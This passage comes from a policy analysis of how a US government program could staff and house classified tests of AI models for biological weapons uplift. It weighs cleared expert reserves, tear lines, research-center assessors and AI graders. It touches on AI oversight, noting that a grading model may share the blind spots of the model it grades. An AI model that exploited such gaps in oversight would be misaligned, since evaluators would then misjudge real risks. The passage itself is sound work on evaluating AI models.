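Several organizations have proposed structures that could ease these limits, although not all of them had biological testing in mind.

| Design | Main limit it eases | Main limit it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | The number of people who need clearances | The center's own experts must be citizens |
| BioCATALYST, a two-level network | Foreign scientists' exclusion from the unclassified work | Clearances for the secret work, and a slow start |
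| Reserve of cleared experts | The wait for hiring and vetting | Citizenship and conflicts of interest |
| Federally funded research centers as assessors | The facility clearance and secure space | The shortage of specialists |

### A small cleared core

The proposal closest to the hypothetical program is the AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). Hersman is a former head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Her center would bring AI companies and intelligence agencies together to share threat information and run classified tests of models. She would start with biology because many people expect AI to create serious risks there, and because companies and the government have no established way to share information about those risks.

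Hersman accepts that clearances will stay slow and limited to citizens, so the center would have a small cleared core and give other people one-time briefings on particular secrets, known as read-ons. She does not explain whether those people would already hold clearances. The ordinary rules would require them to, so a read-on would help a cleared professor join for a day but would not let a foreign postdoc take part.

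Most AI company staff would receive information through tear lines, which are versions of a secret report written for people with a lower clearance or none. Suppose an intercepted message indicates that a particular country has failed to master a production step, and the cleared team concludes that a model gives workable advice on that step. The tear line could leave out the country and the message but name the step and include an instruction to strengthen safeguards there, which would give the company's engineers enough information to act.

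But naming the step might reveal to the foreign government what the United States knows. If the agency removed the step as well, the engineers would learn only that the model could help with some part of weapons production, so they would not know what to fix. Georgetown's CSET supports sharing information with AI companies but acknowledges that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods. This could often be a problem for a test built around a single intelligence report.

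Tear lines also take time to approve. If grading took four working days and the agency needed two weeks to agree on the wording, the company would have less than two weeks of the window left to improve its safeguards. The agency could save time by agreeing on standard wording in advance. Hersman also wants automatic downgrading, which would move reports to a lower classification after a set time.

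An unclassified tear line could still contain export-controlled technical information, so a British engineer might need a license to read it. Hersman says these laws can make it safer for a company to stay silent about a dangerous result than to report it. She proposes legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, which might require Congress to act.

Foreign experts could contribute through their own governments. Hersman thinks a fully joint international center would take too long to negotiate, but suggests links with Britain's AI Security Institute and later with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British virologist might therefore find it easier to help from London, with a British clearance, than from a company in San Francisco.

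The center's greatest weakness is its limited independence. Companies would help govern a body that also tested their models, and the government could not use what they reported to punish them. Those terms might persuade companies to share more information, but they would also make a favorable test result less convincing. Managing the testing separately would reduce this problem.

The idea may be considered soon. In October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force has 120 days to report, until about early February 2027. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, had already proposed making Clayton's office the central point for sharing information on AI risks.

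### A network with an open level and a secret one

A National Academies committee proposed a two-level research network called BioCATALYST, which the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead.

For AI testing, the study with 40 novices could take place at the open level. The health department and the National Science Foundation would plan shared experimental sites, including laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. Foreign postdocs could work there if the rules allowed it. The committee expected only some of the network's experts to need clearances.

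The network would arrive too late for the present generation of models. The committee estimated that building its foundations would take three years and that the whole network could take up to ten to mature. At one model a month, even three years would span 36 models. The committee did not estimate the total cost, and Congress would probably have to pass new laws or provide money.

BioCATALYST would also serve a different purpose, developing new biological materials and living systems for defense, so its experts might know more about manufacturing than about pathogens. The committee wanted the network to show results on known defense needs before pursuing international cooperation, which would delay any formal role for allied countries. An agency could copy the two-level structure without waiting for the network.

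### Experts on call

The government could reduce delays by clearing a reserve of experts before it needs them. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, LawAI found that even fast-track federal hiring takes three to six months. It proposed a national reserve of experts who would keep their normal jobs, train together regularly and join the government for short periods during a crisis.

The hypothetical program would need only a small reserve of experts. Grading 12 models a year would take about 250 days of expert time, and writing the questions would take another 300 in the first year. If each reservist gave 20 days a year, 28 people could do the work. Thirty would be enough to have three experts in each of ten specialties. Top Secret vetting for 30 people would cost the Defense Department about $187,000, and monitoring them afterward would cost less than $3,000 a year.

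The reservists could serve as special government employees, who can work up to 130 days in any 365-day period and keep their outside salaries. But criminal law would bar them from working on matters that affected their own finances, unless they obtained a waiver. A biologist who owns stock in the AI company she works for could therefore have trouble testing its model or a rival's. A university virologist would usually have fewer conflicts, although her research grants or consulting could create some.

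Her university might also worry about what she could work on after she returned. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers have warned employees that substantial government work on a matter will keep them from working on the same matter at the university. LawAI thinks this reading may be overcautious, but the warning could still discourage a scientist who has spent her whole career on one family of viruses.

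The rule that clearances must meet a foreseeable need is another difficulty, because a reserve exists partly for needs that nobody can foresee. A standing program that regularly tested models could justify clearances for its reservists more easily than a reserve that waited for an emergency.

Standing contracts, which let an agency order work as needed, offer a similar solution. Experts told LawAI that an agency with such a contract can usually place an order within weeks, or one to two months at most. An order that took more than 30 days would miss the window, so the agency would have to place it before the model arrived.

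The June 2026 memorandum's AI National Security Strategic Reserve could house such a group if it accepted biologists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes another option, a part-time reserve for the US Tech Force, a federal program that recruits technologists. Tech Force recruits go through the normal clearance process, although agencies have promised to handle them efficiently, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025).

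Past recruitment suggests that 30 people is a realistic number. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that the Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, and that another technology program had 70 fellows in 2024. Finding 30 biologists with the right specialties would still be harder than finding 30 people with general technical skills.

### Research centers as assessors

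The Federation of American Scientists wants the outside assessors for the government's hacking tests to come from federally funded research and development centers. It names four candidates, including a MITRE center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The candidates already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision about each model.

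With this change, the schedule would no longer depend on the facility clearance. It would also separate the people who set the standard from those who check whether a model meets it. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. Even a week's delay would be significant in a 30-day window.

The federation chose its four centers for their experience with AI and computer security, so a biological test would need different centers. Lawrence Livermore and NBACC would be better candidates because both have biologists and NBACC also has the most secure type of laboratory. Neither would be independent of the government, which pays for their work. They could help expose a developer's exaggerations but might find it harder to challenge the government's.

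A national laboratory with about 30 reservists on call would probably suit the hypothetical program best. The laboratory would supply the approvals and computers, and the reservists would fill gaps in its expertise. The program could share its results with AI companies through Hersman's tear lines. Noncitizens would still have no access to the secret questions.

### Would secrecy leave too few experts?

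The case against a classified program is that good tests need practical laboratory skill, and many of the people who have it are postdocs on temporary visas. The program would exclude them, rely on a few senior scientists and keep outsiders from noticing its mistakes. Its results could then be worse than those of an open test.

The citizenship figures strongly support this argument for postdocs, but the rule excludes far fewer laboratory technicians. A program could recruit experienced technicians for their practical skill, which advisory groups have rarely done.

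The effect of a smaller pool also depends on how many specialists the field has. The agency would probably find two citizens among ten specialists, even if all ten were postdocs, but probably not among three. The history of secret reviews is less clear. The Iraqi trailers case is a reason to publish more results, but it does not show that the cleared team was too small.

Supporters of a classified program can reply that most of the work would stay open. In the hypothetical program, only six biologists need the intelligence, while 40 novices and any number of outside scientists could contribute to the laboratory study. This division works when the secret is who has a problem, but if the problem itself is secret, every question about it would reveal something.

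The six would also have great influence over other testers. An article in TIME argues that AI companies and their advisers lack the classified intelligence they need to understand threats. If so, open testers must rely on the cleared team to tell them which dangers to test for, and the team's mistakes would carry over into the open tests. No public study seems to have compared secret and open tests of the same model, so nobody outside the government can say how much the intelligence improves the results.

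Existing laboratories probably have the rooms and basic approvals needed for a question set, but it is less certain that they have enough computing power. The America First Policy Institute says that shortages of classified computing delay or end AI projects, and IAPS wants the Energy Department to buy computing power specifically for running AI models in secure environments. The June 2026 memorandum called for a plan to provide more, but the plan depends on money from Congress.

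Existing laboratories may also have too few biologists. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, urged Congress to create biotechnology centers inside the national laboratories. This suggests that the laboratories could add biologists without building new sites. It does not show that they are too weak for AI testing, because the commission was mainly concerned with competition from China. The case for relying on existing laboratories is much weaker for secret experiments with dangerous pathogens, because the spare capacity of the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) is not public.

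**AI can do more of the evaluation.** This argument has become stronger as models have improved, since even a 2025 model outscored most expert virologists on laboratory problems. An AI system does not need citizenship, although the computer it runs on needs approval. If an AI grader marked all 1,000 answers and experts checked one in ten, the experts' work would fall from 167 hours per model to about 17.

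Using a model as the grader would mostly save time. The agency would still need at least two experts in each specialty to check the grader, and the citizenship rule could leave it without them. The best grader might also be the model under test or a closely related one, with the same gaps in its knowledge. The program could use a model from a different company, but that model would also need to run on the classified system. Hersman wants models in such a center to undergo checks for misuse and manipulation.

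The best way to find out how much of the experts' work AI could replace would be to test both against laboratory results. An agency could take 100 unclassified tasks with known outcomes, ask an AI grader and a group of biologists, which could include foreign postdocs, to predict which would succeed, and publish both scores. If the AI matched the specialists even on techniques that few people had used, the citizenship rule would matter much less for a secret question set.
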